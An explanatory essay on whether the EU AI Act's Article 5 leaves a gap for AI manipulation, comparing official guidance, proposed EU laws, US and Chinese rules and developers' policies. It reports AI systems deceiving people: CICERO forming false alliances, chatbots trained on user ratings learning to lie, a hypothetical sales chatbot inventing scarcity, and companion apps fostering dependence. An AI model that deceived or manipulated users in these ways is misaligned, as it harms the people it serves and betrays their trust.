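Election results won't settle the question, and even a very large trial might not. Suppose a campaign had randomly chosen half of 1.1 million voters to receive its chatbot's texts, then checked public records to see who voted. If turnout is normally about 50%, the 95% interval for the difference in turnout would extend about 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The effects in the table are much smaller than 0.2 points.

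A campaign could learn more by waiting until people reply, then randomly giving some of them a persuasive chatbot and the others one that only explains how to vote, and surveying both groups after the election. With 10,000 replies, the margin of error for the effect on a yes-or-no question would be about 2 points, if everyone answered the survey. An effect close to the 13 or 20 points seen in experiments would show that paid volunteers respond much like real voters, and that attention is the main obstacle. An effect near zero would support Tadepalli's view that experiments make persuasion artificially easy.

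The sceptics and their critics also disagree about how many people will ask chatbots about elections in future. If the share of conversations about elections stays near 0.5% through the next few campaigns, the sceptics' argument about attention will look stronger. If many more people begin to ask chatbots how to vote, what the chatbots tell them will matter much more. Regular audits could show whether the answers lean one way. Researchers could test whether that lean changes votes by repeating the eight-week experiment with a model trained to persuade, among people who raise politics themselves.

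## The argument that the EU's AI Act leaves a manipulation gap

The European Union banned some kinds of AI manipulation without waiting for such studies. Manipulation is the first item on the AI Act's Article 5 list of practices that nobody may sell, deploy or use in the EU. Lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024, and the ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from August 2026. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first review of the list, noted in May 2026 a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions. For now, the debate about a manipulation gap is mostly about how courts and regulators will interpret the one long sentence that bans manipulation.

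### What Article 5 prohibits

The sentence is Article 5(1)(a). It applies to any AI system on the market or in use that meets five conditions:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques aim at, or result in, "materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups.
3. They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
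4. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the ban covers only practices that meet every condition. For example, if a chatbot tricks a shopper into buying something she would have bought anyway, the practice fails the fourth condition.

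Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". This ban doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and it doesn't mention informed decisions. The system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think-tank analysis, gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory financial products. Loneliness, grief and a nervous temperament aren't on the list. The insurer's anxious customer would therefore have to rely on the general ban, unless her anxiety amounts to a disability.

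In a draft leaked in April 2021, the general ban covered systems that manipulate people to their detriment through the design of choices or interfaces. The Commission's official proposal, a week later, was much narrower and covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament then added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if that isn't their objective. Some well-known criticisms of Article 5 are about the 2021 proposal rather than the final text.

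### Boine's argument

Boine wrote about the enacted text. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can manipulate people in new ways, often through messages they can see and without anyone intending it.
2. Article 5 protects the general public only from techniques that are subliminal or purposeful, and only when they lead to significant harm.
3. Other EU laws on digital manipulation cover only part of the rest, such as the design of online platforms and the targeting of political adverts.
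4. Manipulation violates people's autonomy and dignity even when it does no further harm, so a law that protects those rights should cover it.
5. The Act therefore leaves out manipulative practices that it should prohibit.

She supports the first premise partly by arguing that users may not know what a company wants, that it is trying to influence them, which techniques it is using or what information it has about them. A medical AI system, for instance, might recommend treatments made by the company that built it. Facebook may tell users that they are seeing an advert because they liked a certain page, but not what the advertiser inferred from that. Human salespeople also hide their commissions and their tricks, so much of the difference is one of degree. The inferences about users are newer, although personal information made the *Levers* chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

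Her point about intention is stronger. Meta trained an AI system called CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, and tried to make it honest. CICERO still formed false alliances to trick opponents into leaving themselves open to attack. Boine places such cases at one end of a range and deliberately deceptive systems at the other. Systems from companies that optimise for clicks while knowing that some users become addicted fall in between. The experiments that trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings support her point, because those chatbots learned to lie without being told to.

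Boine also describes a "simulated availability cascade". In an ordinary availability cascade, a claim becomes more believable as more people repeat it. A marketer can imitate this for one person by sending them the same message through several apps, so that it seems to come from many sources. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political marketing firm that worked for Donald Trump's campaign and several gun-rights groups in 2016. It reached the same American voters that year through at least four apps and websites. But much of her evidence comes from the firm's own leaked documents, and the figures she quotes from them count how often adverts appeared, which doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote.

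She worries that such targeting gives the most influence to voters who know least about an issue, because they depend most on how someone frames it. In 2008, only 40% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, but 63% said the government had no right to prohibit them. The polls are good evidence that framing matters, but they don't show that the least informed people caused the difference.

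Her last reason concerns contradictory messages, which she calls the Babel technique after the biblical tower whose builders stopped understanding one another. A candidate could promise some voters to defend women's rights and use very conservative language about women with others, without either group seeing what the other was told. Politicians did this long before AI, but a chatbot that talks to every voter separately would make it cheaper and harder to expose. This mainly damages public debate. Article 5 fits it poorly because its test is whether a technique changed a decision and caused significant harm to particular people or groups.

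Not all of these reasons show that AI manipulation differs in kind from human manipulation, but Boine's argument doesn't depend on that claim. There is still a gap if AI systems manipulate people in ordinary ways that Article 5 doesn't cover.

### Rational choosers and subliminal messages

Boine argues that the Act assumes people choose rationally unless something interferes with their reasoning. She quotes a 2021 Commission paper on why the ban left out exploitative profiling and targeting. The paper argued that existing rules on transparency, consent and unfair practices already addressed much of the problem, "thus guaranteeing the free will and choice of people". She replies that even well-informed people have biases, that emotion is part of reasoning, and that people often invent reasons for a choice after making it. In her view, the Act protects children and disabled people reasonably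 well but wrongly expects everyone else to look after themselves.

This criticism fits the 2021 proposal better than the final Act, which protects everyone from manipulative and deceptive techniques. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also covers techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". Its inclusion suggests that lawmakers did not assume informed adults always choose rationally. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret a law.

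Boine objects to the word "subliminal" because it directs attention to something that barely works. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound, played in lorry drivers' cabs, that keeps them driving for longer than is safe. In the research she cites, subliminal messages had limited effects and only under certain conditions, such as when someone was already thirsty and had to choose between two drinks. She attributes the exaggerated fear of them to Cold War stories about brainwashing. The word is also unclear because EU law doesn't define it. The French version of the 2021 proposal referred to techniques that act on people's unconscious, while the German version referred more narrowly to techniques that people don't consciously perceive.

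She suggests reading "subliminal" to include any technique that relies on something the company knows and the person doesn't. That would close much of the gap, but Recital 29 describes subliminal stimuli as ones people "cannot perceive", and people can see, for example, a fake countdown on a shopping site.

The weakness of subliminal messages matters less because Article 5 also bans other techniques. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper about misleading chatbot output, describes the ban as covering manipulation only if it is "intentional, subliminal, and causes appreciable harm". But the enacted text has an "or" between subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, so a visible technique can also fall under the ban. It is harder to determine what "purposefully" means.

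### "Purposefully" and "or the effect"

Boine objects that a developer's purpose is often unclear, and that a system can learn to manipulate even if nobody wanted it to. She adds that the AI Act is a product safety law, and that such laws normally protect people from dangerous products whatever the manufacturer intended.

The words "the objective, or the effect" seem to rebut her argument, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. But those words describe the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique. On a narrow reading, someone must still have chosen the technique because it manipulates. "Or the effect" would then extend the ban only to unusual cases, such as a shop that adds a fake countdown to hurry customers who had already decided to buy, and finds that it also makes others buy things they didn't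 want.

On a broader reading, "purposefully" refers to what the technique is for, whether or not anyone intended that purpose. A line that software keeps because it increases sales has a purpose in that sense. Boine similarly recommends treating as purposeful everything that follows from a company's choices in training, designing and releasing a system. This would include goals the system acquires by itself, but not the results of hacking or unauthorised changes.

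Recital 29 supports the broader reading but doesn't settle the matter. It states that a company doesn't need to have intended significant harm. It also states that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause was outside the company's control, such as a factor it couldn't reasonably foresee. This suggests that courts may assume the intention when the company could have foreseen the result. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, similarly argues that intention in the Act amounts to reasonable foreseeability. Article 5 doesn't require absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, although *Beyond Accuracy* takes the word "purposefully" to imply that it does.

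The "effect" wording therefore considerably weakens the criticism about purpose, but a court could still decide that "purposefully" must add something and adopt the narrow reading. By proposing a broad interpretation, Boine accepts that the text might already cover unintended manipulation. Her remaining objection is that this is not yet certain.

### Manipulation with true information

The Italian lawyer Stefano Faraoni defends a narrower version of the argument in *Why Generative AI Is Not Cyrano de Bergerac*. He contrasts manipulative AI with Cyrano, the hero of a French play, who woos Roxane in the dark while pretending to be another man. Cyrano needs the false identity, but an AI system might learn that Roxane tends to follow other people's opinions, or to do the opposite of what her parents want, and use this to influence her without telling her anything false.

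Faraoni argues that Article 5 does not cover this because it is about informed decisions, and Roxane's information would be correct. He wrote about the Parliament's draft of June 2023, but a later handbook chapter with the same title, *Why Generative AI Is Not Cyrano de Bergerac* (2025), keeps the central claim. It accepts that existing EU law deals with manipulative AI that relies on deception, but argues that the law does not cover some other forms.

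The enacted text partly addresses his argument, because it protects people's ability to make an informed decision, and a person can have accurate information without being able to use it. Someone given forty correct facts about a loan during a panic attack, for example, may be unable to use them. But there are many states between a panic attack and calm deliberation. Suppose the insurer tells its anxious customer a true story about cancer and gives her all the relevant statistics. She might buy cover she doesn't need because the story frightens her, yet a judge could reasonably find that she was still able to make an informed decision.

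*Beyond Accuracy* argues that if regulators treat accuracy as evidence that an authoritative-sounding chatbot isn't manipulative, they may overlook answers that are correct in every detail and still leave people with a false picture. The campaign chatbot that gives five accurate arguments and omits all the others could mislead people this way. Article 5 doesn't exempt accurate statements, but it would be harder to show that they impaired someone's ability to decide.

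Faraoni also objects that authorities can apply the ban only after harm has occurred. This is too strong for the final version, which covers harm that is "reasonably likely". His objection has more force when applied to people's decisions, because the text has no similar wording for decisions that a system is likely to change. An authority might therefore have to show that a system had already changed people's decisions, unless changing them was its objective.

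### Harm that builds up slowly

Krook argues that the Act will probably fail to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot that mirrors its user's mood could deepen a depression over months, even if no single message looked dangerous. His main case is a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza. The man's widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations.

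Recital 29 of the Act explicitly includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", and a death is obviously a significant harm. Krook also thinks such harm is arguably foreseeable now that several cases are public. But it would be hard to attribute the man's death to the chatbot alone, because he was already in despair. A manipulative purpose is also harder to show, because his death didn't serve the company's interest in keeping his attention. Krook notes that nobody brought a criminal or civil case, and suggests that there may not have been enough evidence.

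Another difficulty is that Article 5 requires a decision. A user who becomes more isolated over a year may have made hundreds of small decisions to keep chatting, none of them harmful by itself. A court could treat them as one pattern of behaviour, but someone would have to show that manipulation caused the pattern and that the user would otherwise have lived differently. The companion apps that make users feel guilty about logging off raise the same problem, since losing ten minutes once is trivial but losing ten minutes a day adds up to about 61 hours a year.

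In its 2026 review, the European Commission accepts that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under Article 5. It promises to monitor companion and mental-support chatbots because their use is growing and the existing rules may be inadequate.

### A sales chatbot under Article 5

Suppose an online shop trains its chatbot to maximise purchases. The chatbot learns to tell customers, usually falsely, that only two items are left at this price, just as the airline's chatbot learned to lie about bookings.

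The chatbot has a million conversations over a year. It sells to 7% of customers, while an honest version would sell to 5%, so it makes 70,000 sales instead of 50,000. If the lie puts off nobody who would have bought anyway, it brings in 20,000 extra buyers, who each pay €10 more than the product is worth to them.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Does the sales chatbot meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | It isn't subliminal. It is deceptive, but "purposefully" is open to dispute |
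| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably, since sales rise by two-fifths |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Probably, since customers believe a false claim and hurry |
| A decision not otherwise taken | Yes for 20,000 buyers, no for the other 50,000 |
| Significant harm | Probably not, at €10 each |

The shop could argue that it never asked the chatbot to lie. But Article 5 also covers the use of a system, so a shop that discovers the false claims and keeps the chatbot running has chosen to allow them. The wording might also help the regulator, because "purposefully" may apply to "manipulative" but not to "deceptive".

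The fourth condition is easier to prove for the group than for any individual. A regulator could compare the two versions of the chatbot in a randomised trial and show that the lie caused about 20,000 purchases. But only two in seven buyers bought because of it, so any particular buyer would probably have bought anyway. Article 5 refers to distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", which may allow the regulator to rely on the group result.

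The case most likely doesn't meet the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the effects on individuals should be significant in each case. If regulators follow the guidelines, adding up the buyers' small losses won't be enough, although one could argue that the €200,000 total is significant harm to a group. The AI Act then wouldn't prohibit the chatbot's lie, though it may still be illegal under consumer law.

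Which criticism matters depends on the facts. If the chatbot sold loans and each extra borrower lost €5,000, the harm would probably be significant and the case would depend on the word "purposefully". If the lender aimed the same pitch at people in severe poverty, Article 5(1)(b) could apply without proof of a purposefully manipulative technique. If there really were only two items left, but the chatbot mentioned this only to nervous customers, the case would be the kind Faraoni describes. If the losses were small, even the broadest reading of "purposefully" wouldn't close the gap, because the harm condition still wouldn't be met.

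### Whether the gap depends on superhuman persuasion

The sales chatbot can do more damage than a more persuasive human because it talks to far more customers. If it has 1,000,000 conversations and persuades 2% of customers, who lose €10 each, the total loss is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × €10 = €200,000. A human salesperson who told the same lie might be three times as effective but talk to only 5,000 customers a year, for a loss of 5,000 × 0.06 × €10 = €3,000. The shop would have to hire and pay about 67 such salespeople to do as much damage.

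Boine's argument about commercial manipulation requires only that AI be cheap and widely used. A political campaign struggles to get people's attention, but this is much less of a problem for a shop whose customers already use its chatbot. The gap is widest for AI that is only weakly persuasive but reaches many people. An extremely persuasive AI would in some ways be easier to ban under Article 5, because if it could talk people out of their savings, the harm would clearly be significant.

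Boine's claims about democracy need stronger evidence. She writes that microtargeting "seems to have a decisive impact on elections throughout the world". In the eight-week experiment, however, a covertly persuasive chatbot barely changed political views, and repetition didn't increase the effect. Contradictory messages could still damage public debate without changing many votes, but she doesn't measure that harm.

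A gap also doesn't prove that the law is badly designed. As a benign example of manipulation, Boine describes French bakeries that spread an artificial smell of fresh pastry to attract passers-by. A law that banned every manipulative use of AI would cover equally benign cases. Lawmakers may have wanted to reserve an outright ban for serious cases, and Recital 29 specifically protects common and lawful advertising practices. Boine would remove the harm condition, partly because the damage from manipulative design is often impossible to measure. But if the damage can't be measured, it is also hard to show that it justifies a ban.

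A better argument for including small harms is that the ban overlooks some kinds of loss. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposed counting harm to people's time and to their right to an un-manipulated opinion. This proposal fits the view that the process of manipulation wrongs people, whatever it leads them to do. Someone who cares only about outcomes has less reason to object to the harm threshold in any single case, but should still object to losses that are small for each person but large in total.

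The EU has already amended Article 5 once. The European Commission concluded in its review that the bans on manipulation didn't cover systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. In July 2026, lawmakers added bans on these systems and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission also found that Article 5 already covers "the most harmful instances" of manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and that consumer and platform law may cover such practices whether or not they use AI. The sales chatbot is far from the most harmful instance, so any protection against it would have to come from those other laws.

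## How far official guidance and other laws close the gap

Until a court decides what "purposefully" means, regulators will probably start from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission approved them in February 2025, and they interpret most of the disputed words broadly. They aren't binding. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, the law firm Paul Weiss still expects courts and regulators to find the guidelines persuasive.

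### What the guidelines count as manipulation

The European Commission treats Article 5(1)(a) as a ban on three alternative kinds of technique: subliminal, purposefully manipulative, and deceptive. On this reading, "purposefully" applies only to the manipulative kind. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. The shop whose chatbot gives customers false information about stock therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it never intended to deceive them.

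The Commission defines subliminal techniques broadly, to include influence when a person is unaware "of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on their decisions or opinions. Hardly anyone knows how an advert works on them, so this comes close to Boine's broad reading of "subliminal". Most of the examples are traditional, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. But the Commission also lists drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, and altering their sense of time to make them impatient or dependent. A judge who follows the narrower wording of Recital 29 might reject these last two examples.

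Techniques are purposefully manipulative if they are designed to undermine a person's free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. The second criterion resembles Klenk's idea that manipulation can lie in a system's function. The guidelines explicitly include systems that manipulate people when no human intended it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to exploit the human feedback it is trained on, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The Commission also includes systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance.

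Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that states falsehoods by accident may also fall outside it, particularly if the provider warned users, built in safeguards, and didn't intend the chatbot for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

A transcript can't show whether a false statement was an accident. The airline's chatbot might wrongly confirm a booking because language models make mistakes, or because customers rewarded the lie with high ratings. An authority could find out by comparing the chatbot before and after it was trained on those ratings. Developers usually hold this evidence, so the exception will be hard to apply without access to training records.

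### Which criticisms the guidelines answer

Faraoni objected that a system can manipulate people with correct information. The European Commission's answer draws on consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The Commission adds that to make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few of the insurance chatbot's customers would know that it had picked a cancer story because they were anxious.

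Regulators should normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but when a message is highly personalised, they can ask how it affects a specific individual. This also helps the anxious customer, because the story might not have swayed the average customer.

In the guidelines, the Commission also considers it enough for an authority to show that a system is capable of distorting behaviour, provided there is sufficient evidence that this is likely. The authority doesn't have to show that the system has already changed people's decisions. For example, if a well-being chatbot encourages unhealthy users to exercise without rest or water, an authority wouldn't have to wait for someone to have a heart attack before acting.

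The Commission partly answers Krook's worry about slow harm by accepting that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be obvious at first. It gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, leading to addiction-like behaviour and possibly suicide. It also gives short-term effects more weight if they happen often, which is relevant to a user who loses ten minutes every day. But the companion app example ends in suicidal behaviour, so it gives little guidance on an app that only wastes people's time.

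The harm condition itself still applies. To decide whether harm is significant, regulators should consider its severity, its duration, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The number of victims would count against the sales chatbot, but each victim's loss must still be significant. A loss of €10 isn't, so the guidelines confirm Boine's criticism on this point.

The Commission's guidance also gives companies an argument against the broad readings. The Commission writes that the scope of the prohibitions in Article 5 "should be interpreted narrowly" because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company accused of unintended manipulation would surely quote that line, and a court could agree with it.

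### Lawful persuasion

Material distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines don't prohibit a system that appeals to people's emotions if it is open about this and gives accurate information. They would also allow a music service to detect a listener's mood and suggest matching songs, as long as it avoids playing too many depressing ones. Inside Privacy's *European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that the Commission doesn't regard personalised adverts as inherently manipulative.

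The Commission's approach leaves more room for emotion than some scholars would. In PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, the legal researcher Théo Antunes describes persuasion as convincing someone by logical reasoning. Under that definition, the girl who cried about her school play wasn't persuading her mother, even if her tears were sincere. The Commission is closer to the view that emotions can be a reasonable response to the facts.

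The campaign chatbot that gives five accurate arguments and no counterarguments is still a borderline case. It looks like lawful persuasion if voters know who runs it. But if accurate information can mislead, a regulator could object to what the chatbot left out. The guidelines support either conclusion, and which one applies would probably depend on whether significant harm followed.

### European laws that already apply

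The sales chatbot's lie is illegal whatever Article 5 means. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm or a manipulative purpose. The European Commission explains that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, either.

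The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, which sounds like the rational chooser Boine criticises. But in a 2024 case about an Italian bank, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. The larger limitation is that the directive covers only traders' dealings with consumers, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks people into a conspiracy theory without selling them anything.

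The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Platforms in this sense include social networks and marketplaces, but not an airline's own booking site.

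Whenever a company processes personal data, data protection law requires it to do so fairly. The European data protection authorities regard "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people into choices, as a breach of that duty. This law can also cover some influence that Article 5 misses, because its rules on automated decisions refer to significant effects rather than significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that profiling voters could significantly affect them without causing significant harm.

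But *Levers* found that using personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive. A chatbot that gives every user the same large number of claims may process hardly any personal data, and could comply fully with data protection law while being as persuasive as any system in that study.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires a label that identifies the sponsor, and it restricts the use of personal data to target online adverts. Its definition of advertising might be wide enough to cover a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a policy, as the researchers did in the eight-week experiment. But the regulation doesn't require balance or accuracy, so a properly labelled chatbot can still give voters only one side of an argument.

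The AI Act also requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI. The concern is the distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers.

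This is useful because it directs attention to a model's abilities before anyone has been harmed, but it applies only to very large models. The small Llama model that was made so persuasive in *Levers* is far below the threshold for the duty.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added bans on certain sexual images but did not address the manipulation gap. Two other proposals from that year would do more to close it.

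The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It would keep the directive's protections and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and online profiling. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on it. The rules would apply only a year after the law entered into force.

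Its Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this closes the gap that the Digital Services Act deliberately left, because it applies to businesses of every kind. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements affecting many countries.

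The proposal also lists practices that are always unfair. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade-press article, that the list has 62 items. Ten are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The sales chatbot's "only two left" would fit the scarcity item. A shop might argue that a sentence in a conversation isn't part of the interface, but this wouldn't help it much because the existing ban on misleading statements would still apply.

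*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision". This may be the most important change for companion apps, because a chatbot that makes an adult feel guilty for logging off would then be influencing the kind of decision that consumer law protects, even if the user spends no money.

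*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that the package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Spread over roughly 450 million people, that is about €30 each. None of them would have suffered significant harm under Article 5, so the estimate supports the argument for a law that adds up small losses.

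The directive's description of vulnerability refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal would also add misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could include a bereavement. It would ban adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health information, or that targets people whom the trader knows to be minors. An insurer that inferred that its customer had an anxiety disorder would probably be using health data, but if it had only noticed that she clicks on frightening headlines, the ban might not cover its adverts. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which is missing from the proposal's article on advertising.

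Some rules would apply to AI agents that buy things for people. According to Dolejš, consumers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, sees a duty to provide information as a way to stop these agents from becoming "double agents". Britain's competition regulator has also warned in a paper that AI agents could use dark patterns, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026).

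Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but thinks the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a reasonable worry about settings and choices in general, because if a chatbot persuades someone to trust it, they may well choose to let it buy things without asking.

### Chatbots and children

The other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, deals with emotional dependence more directly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, writes that it would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.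 In Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the aim is to stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors.

This rule applies to the relationship rather than to single messages. An AI companion might tell a lonely child that it missed her, promise always to be there, and suggest that she come back when nobody else understands. Roeingh observes that each message may look harmless and that the dependence may appear only after months.

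It's hard to say when attachment becomes dependence. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking chatbot made signs of dependence about 4 percentage points more common. A regulator could call that effect likely or small. Detecting it took four weeks and more than 2,000 people, and few ethics committees would let a company run the same test on lonely children.

The proposal would also stop chatbots from using what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A chatbot that forgets everything is less likely to feel like a friend, but it could also miss the significance of a remark by a child who had mentioned suicide the night before, which the safety exception is meant to prevent. Roeingh adds that the rule doesn't expressly address training, although training on users' approval may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable. The rule also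 wouldn't protect adults, who are the participants in almost all the experiments on companion chatbots.

The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

### The United States and China

American federal law doesn't specifically ban AI manipulation, but its general consumer law is better suited to small losses than Article 5 is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant it to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 1980 policy statement,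 the FTC accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The company running the sales chatbot would therefore have a poor defence, since it took €10 from each of 20,000 buyers.

Several states have more specific rules. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a breach can sue. New York's companion law requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. Neither companion law forbids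 a chatbot from pleading with an adult not to end the conversation.

The American constitution makes a broader ban difficult. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much that is misleading, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a judge in Florida declined to rule that it did. Rules on disclosure and product safety probably have a better chance of surviving than a rule about which arguments a chatbot may use.

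China has considered a much more direct approach. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Companies could not make it a design goal to replace human relationships or make users dependent. They had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

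The last of these rules describes the guilt-tripping companion almost exactly, and it applies even without significant harm. In that respect the draft was closer to what Boine wants than anything in force in Europe. But the draft also prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. A regulator with those powers can suppress criticism of the government while protecting users from chatbots, and the rules don't restrain the government's own attempts to influence people.

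### Developers' own policies

The companies that make chatbots have written rules of their own, and they disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

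Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It described this as an ability that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure this ability in their nine experiments. Gemini's effects varied with the topic and the country, which makes a threshold hard to set.

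The companies differ less than they appear to. Both reserve their strongest precautions for very large harms, and a chatbot that wastes ten minutes a day for each of a million people would probably not trigger either framework. Limits on ordinary manipulation depend on the rules for a model's everyday behaviour. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, requires the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This combines two of the philosophical accounts of manipulation, subverted reason and hidden influence.

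A company's own rules can be stricter than any law, because they don't require proof of harm. But the company can change them whenever it likes, as OpenAI did, and users can't enforce them. A company that trains its model on users' approval may also reward behaviour that its own rules forbid.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of Article 5 has barely begun, although the rules on penalties have applied since August 2025. The best-known cases against companion apps and manipulative design were brought under other laws.

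Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025 for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and having no effective way to keep children out. Data protection law can therefore restrain a companion app in practice. But such a case may settle little about manipulation, because the authority didn't have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone.

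In September 2025, the US FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and profit from companion chatbots, but it did not accuse them of breaking the law. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida lawsuit and several similar ones. Settlements can compensate families, but they do not produce a ruling on when a chatbot's influence becomes unlawful.

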